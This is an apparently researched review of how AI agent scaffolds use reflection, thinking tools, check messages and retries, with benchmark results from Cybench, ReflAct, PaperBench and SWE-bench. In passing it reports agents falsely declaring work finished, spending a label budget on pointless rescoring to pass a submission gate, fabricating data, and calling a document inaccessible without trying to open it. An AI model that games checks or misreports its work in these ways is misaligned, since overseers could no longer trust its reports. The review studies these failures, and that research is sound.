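A thought in the original ReAct prompt could be a plan, a guess or a comment on a search result, and many actions in the ALFWorld demonstrations had no thought before them. Some scaffolds are stricter and require the model to assess the last observation in a labelled part of its response before it gives an action. A parser then extracts the action from the same response, so this kind of reflection turn adds text but doesn't require another call to the model. Like any other thought, the assessment affects the action only by adding text to the context.

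To measure how much a thought narrows the choice of action, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, calculated the entropy of the model's probabilities over actions, which is higher when the model is less certain:

H = −Σₐ π(a | context) log π(a | context)

Over 134 ALFWorld games with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is natural, 1.23 is equivalent to an even choice among three or four actions, while 0.30 means the choice is nearly settled. However, a more certain model isn't necessarily more accurate. When the researchers tried several different thoughts at one point in a game about heating an apple, a relevant thought concentrated the probability on the heating command, but thoughts with wrong or conflicting information made unsuitable actions more likely. Forcing a model to reflect can therefore hurt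 performance if its assessments are often wrong.

### The five fields in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that must reflect this way at every step. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which security professionals break into a deliberately flawed system to find a secret string, the flag. The agent types commands into a Linux terminal, and each of its responses has five fields. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, reused the format and printed its instructions, which the table paraphrases.

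| Field | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Reflection | What the last observation means and, after an error, what caused it and how to fix it |
| Plan and Status | The whole plan, with the steps done so far and their results, copied from the previous response if nothing has changed |
| Thought | What it is doing now and why |
| Log | A numbered list of the exact commands it has already run |
| Action | One command, or the final answer |

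These fields also serve as the agent's long-term memory. At step *t*, the scaffold shows the model only the initial prompt m₀ and the last three pairs of response *r* and observation *o*:

mₜ = (m₀, rₜ₋₃, oₜ₋₃, rₜ₋₂, oₜ₋₂, rₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The agent loses anything older unless one of its last three responses repeats it. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that asks for a one-time code. One of the supplied files contains a working username and password, and another contains a flaw that lets an attacker skip the code. If the agent opens the file with the password at step 2, it can see the contents only through step 5. If it wrote the password under Plan and Status and kept copying it into later responses, it still has the password when it writes its attack at step 10. An agent that outputs only commands would have to find the file again, with no record of having opened it.

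### What the fields were worth

Zhang and colleagues tested the fields on their two strongest models by removing everything except the action. Each agent got three attempts per task, with up to 15 steps per attempt, and the best attempt counted. They also ran a version that gave hints by splitting each task into a series of questions that lead up to the flag, such as which file contains the login details.

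| Score (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five fields | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, action only | GPT-4o, five fields | GPT-4o, action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag found, no hints | 17.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Flag found, with hints | 17.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| Average share of questions answered | 51.1 | 49.5 | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With 40 tasks, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points. Without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks with the fields and six without them, while GPT-4o solved seven with them and five without. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. With the fields, GPT-4o scored 12.5% in a single attempt, the same as it scored without them in three attempts. The results with hints are also inconsistent. GPT-4o found three more flags with the fields but answered a smaller share of the intermediate questions.

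The tasks also limited how much results could differ between the two prompts, because most of the 40 were too hard for the agents under either one. Without hints, no agent solved any task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest had taken almost 25 hours.

Even a large gap would not have shown how much reflection helps, because the comparison removed four fields at once. The action-only agent lost its plan and its list of past commands as well as its assessment of the last observation. In a scaffold with a three-step memory, the plan and the command list may well matter more than the assessment. Zhang and colleagues did not run the two versions needed to separate these effects, one that drops only the Reflection field and one that keeps all the fields but shows the model its full history. Their results are also from 2024, and a current agent with a much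 longer context has less need to copy its notes from one response to the next.

### Feedback from the tools

An agent that sees its full history may get much of the benefit of reflection from the environment. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) tested assistants on 1,032 phone tasks, such as sending messages and setting reminders, with a second model playing the user. The usual two-sentence prompt told the agent not to guess tool inputs and to ask when a request was ambiguous. For four models, the paper compared this prompt with a ReAct prompt. The score, out of 100, measures how closely a run matches the key events that a correct solution must contain.

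| Model | Minimal prompt | ReAct prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 73.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 63.7 |

Every score changed by less than one point, and the ranking stayed the same. The simulated user made mistakes in about 8% of conversations, so differences this small mean little.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent already works through the problem by exchanging messages with the tools and the user, which leaves little for written reasoning to add. In one task, the user wants to send a message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent tries to send it, gets a connection error, switches the service on and tries again. The error message nearly states the fix, so the model hardly needs to be told to ask what went wrong. If this explanation is right, written reasoning should help more where failures are uninformative,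 as in ALFWorld, where an impossible command returns only "Nothing happens." However, the ReAct prompt asked for reasoning in general, so this experiment doesn't show what effect a field devoted to the last observation would have.

### Comparing the current state with the goal

Kim and colleagues argue that the content of the thought matters more than whether there is one. They found that ReAct agents often lose track of where they are or what they are holding. One agent looking for a bar of soap took a soap bottle out of a cabinet by mistake and put it back. Its next thought was to search the same cabinet again, and it got stuck in a loop. Another agent saw a cup of lead on a table and left for the furnace without picking it up.

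The usual ReAct instruction tells the model to think about its current condition and plan its future actions. ReflAct changes this to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". For example, a ReAct agent that finds a spray bottle notes that it should take the bottle next, while a ReflAct agent notes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle and is closer to its goal of putting the bottle on the toilet.

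Such a reflection can also correct a mistake. In one game, the agent had to cool a lettuce and tried to use the fridge, but nothing happened. In its reflection, it noted that it was holding the lettuce at the countertop and had to be at the fridge for the command to work. It walked there and succeeded.

The researchers compared ReflAct with ReAct, an agent that wrote no thoughts, and an agent that wrote a single plan at the first step and only actions after that. They tested them on 134 ALFWorld games, 211 simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and 20 text adventures (Jericho). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

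| Model and tasks | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ALFWorld | 76.1 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, ScienceWorld | 50.2 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o, Jericho | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ALFWorld | 43.3 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ScienceWorld | 21.8 | 37.0 | 35.5 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Jericho | 5.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
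| Llama-3.1-70B, ALFWorld | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ScienceWorld | 46.4 | 53.1 | 52.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Jericho | 5.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 21.6 | 29.1 | 30.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ScienceWorld | 14.2 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Jericho | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

ReflAct scored at least as high as ReAct in every row, but the gains vary a lot. Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.4% on ALFWorld. That average depends heavily on the smallest model, whose score more than doubled, while the other three models improved by about 13% on average. ReflAct's lead with GPT-4o on Jericho comes from solving seven games instead of four.

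The stronger models also did about as well with one initial plan as with ReAct's repeated thoughts. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, the two methods scored within a point on all three sets of tasks. Both models did worse with no thoughts at all. The smallest model's successes on ScienceWorld fell by almost half when it planned only once, which the researchers attribute to weaker models forgetting or failing to follow the plan.

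To find out which part of the reflection mattered, Kim and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B state only its current situation or only its goal before each action. Both versions did worse than ReAct. Having the model state both and then reason about the next action raised its ALFWorld score to 39.6%, still well below ReflAct's 60.5%. On the other two sets, this version did worse than ReAct. These results support their view that the benefit comes from relating the situation to the goal. They tested this only on the model that gained the most from ReflAct, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

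The prompts also differed in their demonstrations. Each prompt contained one, and for ReflAct the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the demonstration's thoughts as reflections. In the ALFWorld demonstration, the ReAct version has thoughts before three of the six actions, while the ReflAct version has a reflection before all six, so the model may have learned to think more often as well as differently. In the ScienceWorld demonstration, both versions have a thought before every action, and there ReflAct's average gain in tasks solved was only about 9%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't settle whether the extra reflections contributed to ReflAct's gains. A fair test would change the instruction and keep the number of thoughts the same. The study did not include a zero-shot version of the experiment.

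### Models that already reason before acting

None of the models in these comparisons was a reasoning model. A reasoning model may assess each result unprompted, so a required reflection may only repeat what it has already worked out. An episode in *BountyBench* suggests this. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, got a "403 Forbidden" error when it tried to create data on a server. In its thinking, it worked out that its account could only view data, and it planned an attack that used existing data instead. This thinking already answered the questions in the Reflection field, which the prompt still required the model to fill in.

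Zhang and colleagues kept the five fields for all their custom agents, including those with reasoning models, but removed them when they ran two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. OpenAI's o3 fixed 90% of the security flaws when run in Codex CLI and 35% in the custom scaffold, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited more flaws when run in the custom scaffold (67.5%) than in Claude Code (57.5%). Neither gap is strong evidence about the effect of the fields, because the commercial agents also had different file-editing tools and no 50-step limit.

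Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*. They ran two ordinary models and two reasoning models as ReAct agents, with and without the prompted thought, on 55 tasks each from ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. The table gives the number of tasks solved, first with the thought and then without it, calculated from their percentages.

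| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA | All 165 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 → 42 | 39 → 43 | 15 → 17 | 100 → 102 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 → 46 | 39 → 48 | 17 → 18 | 108 → 112 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 46 → 44 | 43 → 39 | 24 → 22 | 113 → 105 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 49 → 52 | 42 → 49 | 17 → 24 | 108 → 125 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without the prompted thought on all three sets, as expected if the thought were redundant and interfered. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse without it on all three. Only Claude's total changed enough to suggest more than chance, and only barely. The two ordinary models needed the thought in ALFWorld, where they had to keep track of a long search, but did better without it in the shopping tasks. So the effect of a prompted thought depends on the task and the model, and "reasoning model" is too broad a category to predict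 it.

### Anthropic's "think" tool

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to make reflection optional. The developer adds a tool called `think` whose only input is a piece of text. According to the tool's definition, reproduced in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025), it obtains no new information and changes no data, but only appends the thought to the log. In terms of the 2022 formalism, a call to `think` is a thought in the form of an action. The model decides when to call `think`, typically after another tool has returned a result that the model needs to check.

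Anthropic tested the tool with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, where an agent handles customer service requests under a written company policy. The tool raised the success rate on retail requests from 78.3% to 81.2%. On airline requests, which have a more complicated policy, the rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0%, but only when the prompt also contained examples of how to reason about such requests. Without those examples, the tool did about as well as the model's built-in extended thinking, and both fell well short of 57.0%. Much of the 20-point gain therefore came from the examples, so crediting all of it to reflection would confuse the effects of two settings that a scaffold controls. On SWE-bench, adding a similar tool raised the score by an average of 1.6%.

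Anthropic found no benefit when a task required only one tool call, several independent calls, or simple instructions. In December 2025, it added a note to the original post recommending extended thinking over a dedicated tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved.

Forcing the model to use such a tool has worked less well. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) required a `think` call before every step on τ-bench's retail and airline requests and ToolSandbox's phone tasks, and found no consistent improvement. This may be because an optional tool lets the model skip reflection when the next step is obvious, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

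### Where extra thinking has helped since

The clearest recent gain comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one into the other. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing the private scratchpad from one part of an agent cut the cost by 32% but lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%, a larger drop than chance would explain. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from losing the extra text or from losing a separate place to write it. Without that scratchpad, the agent still solved more puzzles than a single chain-of-thought prompt, which solved 30.0%, so most of the agent's advantage came from dividing up the work and running code to check candidate rules.

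Results are similar for agents that control a simulated body. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 think before each action. Scores rose on perception and planning, especially on long tasks, but fell on basic movements.

Thinking has added little when a task is hard for other reasons. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested whether reasoning before each search helps a model pick the right tools from a large collection. With reasoning, a small Qwen3 model improved on one measure of accuracy, from 0.316 to 0.331, but fell on another, F1, from 0.531 to 0.496. Turning on the built-in thinking of three general-purpose models didn't improve their overall results either.

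*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave coding agents reports of bugs that did not exist, so the correct response was to leave the code unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini left it unchanged in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. An agent that assumes it must change something can reflect at length on what to change, so telling it that doing nothing is allowed helps more with this failure than additional reasoning does.

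### Overthinking

Longer reasoning can also take the place of looking. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking in agents as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They analysed 4,018 trajectories from 19 models on SWE-bench Verified and identified three forms of it:

- *Analysis paralysis*: the agent keeps elaborating its plan and hardly acts.
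- *Rogue actions*: after an error, it issues a chain of dependent commands at once without waiting to see whether the earlier ones worked.
- *Premature disengagement*: it gives up or declares the task finished because of what it predicts will happen, without checking.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each trajectory for overthinking from 0 to 10, without being told whether the repair had worked. Its scores agreed closely with those of four human experts on a sample of 20. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as ordinary ones, and higher scores were associated with fewer successful repairs. This correlation doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures, because hard tasks may produce both long deliberation and failure. Quitting early also counts as overthinking, and it can cause failure directly.

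OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of tasks at high reasoning effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. So more reasoning helped on average, even though overthinking was associated with failure. Cuadron and colleagues then ran the low-effort version twice and kept whichever solution had the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of tasks for $800, and choosing among three runs solved 30.3%. Unlike gold-label stopping, this method doesn't require the correct answer, so a real user could apply it. Part of the gain comes from having more attempts to choose from.

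Other researchers have seen similar failures. In one of the tool tests by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86%. The researchers traced R1's low score to it making up data when real results weren't available. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a coordinating model did worse with thinking on. It did a calculation in its reasoning instead of running code and got it wrong. It rewrote a good search query to confirm an existing assumption. It also concluded that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

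In all three cases, the agent fails to get an observation, so a field for interpreting the last observation can't help. The field might help with rogue actions if the scaffold accepts only one command per response, because having to interpret each result before issuing the next command makes it harder for the model to act without waiting for results.

### Reasoning models as reflectors

Another option is to use different models to act and reflect. Zhou and colleagues paired ordinary models as actors with reasoning models as reflectors, and tested them on generating, carrying out and revising plans. The reflector wrote its critique after a failed attempt, as in Reflexion, so this method is closer to retrying than to reflecting before each action, but it still shows whether better reasoning produces better reflection.

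The results depended heavily on the actor. When Llama 3.1 70B generated plans, it scored 51% with its own critiques and 78% with DeepSeek-R1's. GPT-4o scored 36% with its own critiques and 35% with R1's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 80% to 91% with R1's critiques and to 89% with GPT-4o's, which is only one fewer task out of 55. Much of Claude's gain may therefore have come from getting critiques from another model, whether or not it was a reasoning model. On the tool-use tests, changing the reflector made little difference.

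Zhou and colleagues conclude that an ordinary actor with a reasoning reflector performs best, but in their planning tests DeepSeek-R1 matched or beat the best mixed pairs when it both acted and reflected. It scored 100% on generating plans, 98% on carrying them out and 98% on revising them, while the best mixed pairs scored 91%, 98% and 96%. A mixed pair may still be worth using to save money or time, since reasoning models generally took longer and used more text.

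## Extra turns before the agent submits its answer

An agent decides for itself when it has finished, so it may stop with most of its budget unused or submit faulty work that one more test would have exposed. METR considers the second failure easy to fix with a reminder. To prevent early stopping, evaluators use a continue message, which tells an agent that is about to stop to keep working. To catch faulty work, they use a check message, which asks the agent to review its work before the answer counts. After either message, the agent continues the same attempt with its files and context intact, without being told whether its answer is right. A full retry starts a new attempt.

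### How the two messages work

According to UK AISI, the continue message in Inspect's ReAct agent deals with a simple oversight, in which the model writes that it is going to call a tool and then doesn't call it. The control flow is roughly this:

```
repeat until the agent reaches a limit:
    reply = model(context)
    add reply to context
    if reply calls submit:
        return its answer
    else if reply calls another tool:
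        run the tool and add the result to context
    else:
        add "carry on, or submit if you are done" to context
```

An agent that calls `submit` too early never sees this message. To catch that case, the scaffold has to remove the `submit` tool or intercept the call.

An evaluator can build a check message in Inspect by turning off the `submit` tool and supplying a function for the `on_continue` setting. According to UK AISI's reference documentation, *inspect_ai.agent*, the scaffold calls this function on every pass through the loop. The function returns `True` to continue, a string to add to the context before continuing, or `False` to stop.

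```
checks_left = 1

on_continue(state):
    if the last reply called a tool:
        return True
    if checks_left > 0:
        checks_left = checks_left - 1
        return "Test your work against the task and fix any faults."
    return False
```

When the `submit` tool is off, a reply that calls no tool means the agent has finished. The first such reply triggers the check, and the next one ends the run.

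A check message goes to every agent, so an agent with a correct answer has to recognise that the answer is correct. The extra attempts that Inspect can allow come only after a wrong submission.

Some coding agents receive a check message of this kind when they first submit. *OS-Bench* (2026), a test of moving software between operating systems, and *ContextWeaver* (2026), a method for managing an agent's memory, print nearly the same text. The message lists all the agent's changes and tells it to rerun the script that reproduces the fault if the code has changed since the last run, to delete that script, to restore any test files to their original state, and to submit again to confirm. Deleting the script and restoring the test files are cleanup, and only rerunning the script can reveal that the repair doesn't work, which it does by producing a new observation.

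### Agents that could not stop early

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) shows how much early stopping can matter. Agents had to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, with 12 hours and one GPU for each. A language model graded every submission against a detailed rubric, and the score is the weighted percentage of requirements met.

The basic agent was a ReAct loop adapted from Inspect. Its prompt told the model to keep working until time ran out, and the researchers had renamed the `submit` tool "end task" to discourage early use. Most models still stopped early, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Those that stopped wrote that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve, often on the grounds that the task called for only a partial replication.

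The researchers then built an iterative agent with no tool for ending the task. The model was prompted to take only the next step, and if it replied without a tool call, it received a message that plenty of time remained and that it should do the most important parts first. The researchers tested three models with this agent. The table gives scores with the basic agent and then the iterative one, overall and for each type of requirement.

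| Model | Overall | Writing the code | Running it | Matching the paper's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 → 8.5 | 5.1 → 16.4 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.4 → 0.3 |
| o1 | 13.2 → 24.4 | 19.5 → 43.3 | 5.7 → 4.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 → 16.1 | 35.4 → 27.5 | 1.8 → 1.1 | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Switching from the basic agent to the iterative agent reversed the ranking of the two best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well ahead of o1 with the basic agent but well behind it with the iterative agent. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 ran only with the basic agent and scored between 3.2 and 6.0.

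o1's average score rose on all 20 papers. More than a third of o3-mini's gain came from one paper, on which its score rose from 2% to 46%. Claude's average fell on 14 of the 20 papers.

The agents also spent almost all of the extra time writing more code. Neither o1 nor o3-mini got better at producing code that ran in a fresh environment, and o1 still matched none of the published results. A 36-hour run did little more for o1, which scored 26.0, and hourly snapshots show that it made most of its progress in the first hour. A 12-hour run cost about $400 per paper, and much of that money was spent on very little progress.

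Claude's lower score doesn't show that extra time hurt it, because the iterative agent changed the prompts as well as the stopping rule. Claude had rarely stopped early before, so it had less to gain from the new rule, but the new prompts could still affect it. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suggest that Claude might have beaten o1 if they had kept the basic agent's prompts and removed only its ability to stop, but they did not test that version.

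### Using more of the budget and using it better

A June 2026 experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, separated two ways an agent can benefit from being made to keep working. The agent had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems that a hidden judge would like. It could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting batches of poems for scoring, and it had a budget of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 scores, or labels. The final measure was how well the judge liked new poems written from the agent's last prompt. The experiment used five judges with different preferences.

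If a run uses *n* labels and gains *e* points per label on average, its total improvement is

improvement = n × e

An intervention can raise *n* by keeping the agent working longer, or *e* by making each label more useful. Without intervention, the agent used a smaller share of its labels as the budget grew, so *n* had room to rise at the largest budget. The researchers tried four scaffold changes at that budget, each combined with a prompt described below.

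| Change | What the scaffold does | What happened with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Work-harder message | Saves each submission and tells the agent to keep improving it | Most runs declared that nothing was left to try and stopped using labels |
| Submission gate | Saves each submission and says that the final test opens once 95% of labels are spent | The agent spent nearly all its labels, but wasted many of them |
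| Handoff | Replaces the agent at each submission with a fresh one, which gets a summary and all the files | Among the highest scores |
| Compaction | Shortens the agent's context after every 40,000 tokens | Among the highest scores |

The first two are continue messages, as described above, and both failed. In 13 of 15 runs with the work-harder message, the agent said that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas. It kept replying but requested no more labels, with more than half of the budget left on average. Agents subject to the submission gate used the labels, but towards the end they rescored old prompts in very large batches just to reach the threshold. The gate therefore raised *n* but lowered *e*, and would have looked successful to an evaluator who checked only budget use.

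The prompt raised *e*. It advised the agent to test different hypotheses and examine good and bad examples. It also said that the judge's taste was learnable, near-perfect scores were possible, and a score of about 4 was far from the best. Agents with this prompt did not use more labels, but they learned more from each one. The statement about learnability seemed to account for most of the effect. On its own, it raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412 with 1,000 labels.

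Saying that a near-perfect solution exists also gives the agent information about the task. A user with a new problem may not know whether such a solution exists, so a test that provides this fact measures what the agent can do when it has that information. In this respect, the prompt is more like a demonstration than a reminder to try harder.

Prompting and handoffs together roughly doubled the final score at every budget. With 10,000 labels, the agent both used more labels and gained more from each. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested handoffs with a budget of 1,000 labels, where the agent already used nearly all of them. They ran five agents in succession, each with 200 labels and a handoff to the next. Scores still rose, so handoffs must also have improved how the agents used their labels.

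The gain required more computation, as agents with handoffs or compaction wrote about 2.4 times as much text for the same number of labels. They improved at about the same rate per token they wrote as an ordinary agent with the same prompt, but kept going for longer. Handoffs and compaction therefore make better use of a limited supply of labels, but use up more of a limited computation budget. The tasks were also unusually favourable to persistence, because the agent could always get another informative score. Most agents about to submit a bug fix or a research answer cannot do this.

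### Asking an agent to check again

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested a check message on a web agent running Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The agent attempted 62 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. When the agent gave its answer, the scaffold prompted it to pause, look at the page again, and either confirm the answer, revise it or continue the task.

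In one run, the agent had to change an address. It saw the right address displayed and declared the task finished. After the check message, it noticed that the task required an edit and clicked the edit button. Overall, the agent changed its action after about a quarter of these checks.

The researchers compared the message with two other uses of extra computation, each applied once. The first made the model think for longer before every action, and the second sampled several actions at every step and took a majority vote.

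| Method | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 23.8 |
| Longer thinking at each step | 24.8 |
| Vote among several actions | 25.0 |
| Check message | 26.1 |
| Check message and longer thinking | 26.3 |
| Check message and vote | 27.4 |

Each figure is an average of three runs. On 62 tasks, the check message's gain of 2.3 points is between one and two more tasks solved per run, so the table is weak evidence on its own. Repeated checks raised the success rate to about 28%, while the other methods gained less than 3 points with a similar amount of computation.

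Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to new information, since an agent that checks can open another page. Consistent with this, a longer prompt that made the agent summarise, verify and weigh its options before every action scored 23.3%, no better than the ordinary prompt.

The checks also lowered success on map tasks, and the researchers saw the agent abandon correct answers after repeated prompting. Overall performance started to decline too when there were too many checks.

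Coding agents have gained less. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, on the 500 real software faults of SWE-bench Verified. After submitting, the agent went through up to three audits in which it could read the code, run tests and revise its repair. It solved 184 faults (36.8%) with the audits, compared with 189 (37.8%) in a single attempt without them, which took less than a quarter of the steps. The five-fault difference could be chance, but the audits clearly didn't improve results enough to justify the extra steps.

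Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The agent had usually settled on one part of the code during its first attempt, and it rechecked only that part. Running tests helped little, because an agent that misunderstands a bug can write a test based on the same misunderstanding, and its incorrect fix will pass.

Checking can help considerably if the check is able to fail, and a stricter kind of check did better in work by Mohsin and colleagues. Their scaffold ran the agent's own test twice, once with the repair and once without it. A useful test passes with the repair and fails without it. If the test passes both times, it did not detect the fault, and the scaffold gives the repair no credit. A search over up to eight candidate repairs solved 52.8% of the faults with this check, and 47.4% without the comparison between the two versions.

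### When checking does more harm than good

Suppose that an agent is right on a share *p* of tasks when it first tries to stop. Extra turns then fix a share *f* of its wrong answers and break a share *b* of its correct ones. The score changes by

Δ = f(1 − p) − bp

If a check breaks correct answers at rate *b* and fixes wrong ones at rate *f*, an agent that is right 25% of the time gains accuracy when *b* is less than 3*f*. An agent that is right 90% of the time loses accuracy when *b* is more than *f*/9. The same check message can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one, even if both review their work equally well.

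*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a strong model, GPT-5.5, which solved 407 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and then reviewed each repair using written procedures for finding errors. The review fixed 8 of the 93 failures (*f* = 8.6%) and broke 2 of the 407 successes (*b* = 0.5%), which raised the total solved to 413, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. The gain could still be due to chance (p = 0.11).

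The prompts forbade the agent to run tests, so it could only reread the code. That may explain one of the two losses, in which the revised repair used a variable before assigning it a value. Running the affected code once would probably have exposed the mistake.

The score also did not reflect some of the review's effects. The review changed the code in 86 of the 405 tasks solved both before and after it. Zhai and colleagues later ran targeted tests on nine of these changes, which were not a random sample, and confirmed that six had corrected the code to behave as the task or the documentation required. Extra turns can therefore improve the work without improving the score, because the faulty versions had already passed the benchmark's own tests.

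### A neutral message as the control

Most of these experiments compare an agent that received a message with an agent that stopped. The first agent also had more turns, and it might have used them just as well after being told only to carry on. To find out, an evaluator can save each run at the moment the agent first tries to stop and continue it in three ways:

- **Stop:** score the answer as it stands.
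- **Neutral message:** tell the agent to proceed, without suggesting that it check anything.
- **Check message:** ask the agent to review its work, with the same tools and the same number of extra turns.

Comparing the neutral message with stopping shows the effect of a longer run, while comparing the check message with the neutral one shows the effect of asking for reflection. Inspect's default continue message would work well as the neutral message because it asks the model to use its best judgement and doesn't mention errors or checking. No message is perfectly neutral, since an agent may take any reply to its answer as a hint that the answer was wrong. This is another reason to count both the right answers that become wrong and the wrong answers that become right in each condition.

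Zhai and colleagues came closest to this design in a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8. Two copies of the agent started from the same first repair and message history. One reviewed its work using the written procedures, and the other did an ordinary review. The original repairs solved 33 of 44 tasks, compared with 33 after the guided reviews and 32 after the ordinary reviews. Including the ordinary review made it possible to separate the effect of the procedures from that of a second look, and neither visibly changed the score. Because both conditions were reviews, the test doesn't show what a plain instruction to continue would have done.

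It also shows that agents with the same turn limit may not use the same number of turns. Both reviews could take up to 200 turns, but the guided one averaged 26 and the ordinary one 15. An agent that receives a neutral message may submit again at once, and so take far fewer turns than one that receives the check message. The scaffold can correct for this by repeating the neutral message until both agents have taken the same number of turns on the same task. If the two then score alike, the agent was stopping too early, and a larger budget with a later stopping point would have helped as much as the request to reflect.

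## Critique and retry after a finished attempt

In a full retry, unlike after a check message, the scaffold resets the environment, and the agent keeps only a short written critique of its old attempt. The scaffold also needs some signal that the old attempt failed, because otherwise it would discard successful attempts too. How much a retry helps depends heavily on where that signal comes from.

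### From a failed attempt to a lesson

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop with three components. An actor, such as a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt. A self-reflection model, which can be the same language model with a different prompt, explains what went wrong.

1. The actor works through the task and leaves a trajectory τ₀.
2. The evaluator Mₑ turns the trajectory into a score, r₀ = Mₑ(τ₀), which is often just "success" or "failure".
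3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson of a few sentences.
4. The scaffold stores the lesson, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the stored lessons in its context. It usually keeps only the last one to three lessons so that the prompt stays short.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the scaffold reaches its limit. The model's weights never change, so only the lessons and chance can make a second attempt differ from the first.

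In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, then reached desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It took the mug, wrote that it now had to find a lamp, and tried to go to desk 1, where it already stood. Nothing happened, so it moved to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch on a lamp. After the attempt failed, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp.

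The diagnosis was wrong, since the successful attempt also took the mug first. Knowing the lamp's location is what helped, and only because the reset had put every object back in the same place. A retry therefore partly measures memory of one particular environment, which can't help an agent that gets a single chance in an unfamiliar house.

Across 134 games, a GPT-3 agent with these lessons solved 130 within 12 attempts. Shinn and colleagues also ran the same agent without the lessons. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts and finished about 22 percentage points behind. Both agents started over when they had repeated an action with the same response more than three times or used more than 30 actions. Because both had the same chances to retry, the gap is good evidence that the lessons helped in this game.

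### Where the success signal comes from

People evaluating agents can choose among several signals, which differ in how often they are wrong and whether a real user would have access to them.

| Success signal | Who would have it in real use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests supplied with the task | A programmer who already has tests | Weak tests pass faulty code |
| Unit tests the agent writes | Anyone whose agent can run code | The tests may share the agent's misunderstanding |
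| Reward from the environment | Anyone, if the environment reports success | Many real tasks report nothing |
| The model's own judgement | Anyone | The model may reject good work or accept bad work |
| Gold labels (the correct answers) | Nobody who still needs the answer | The score includes help that the agent won't have |

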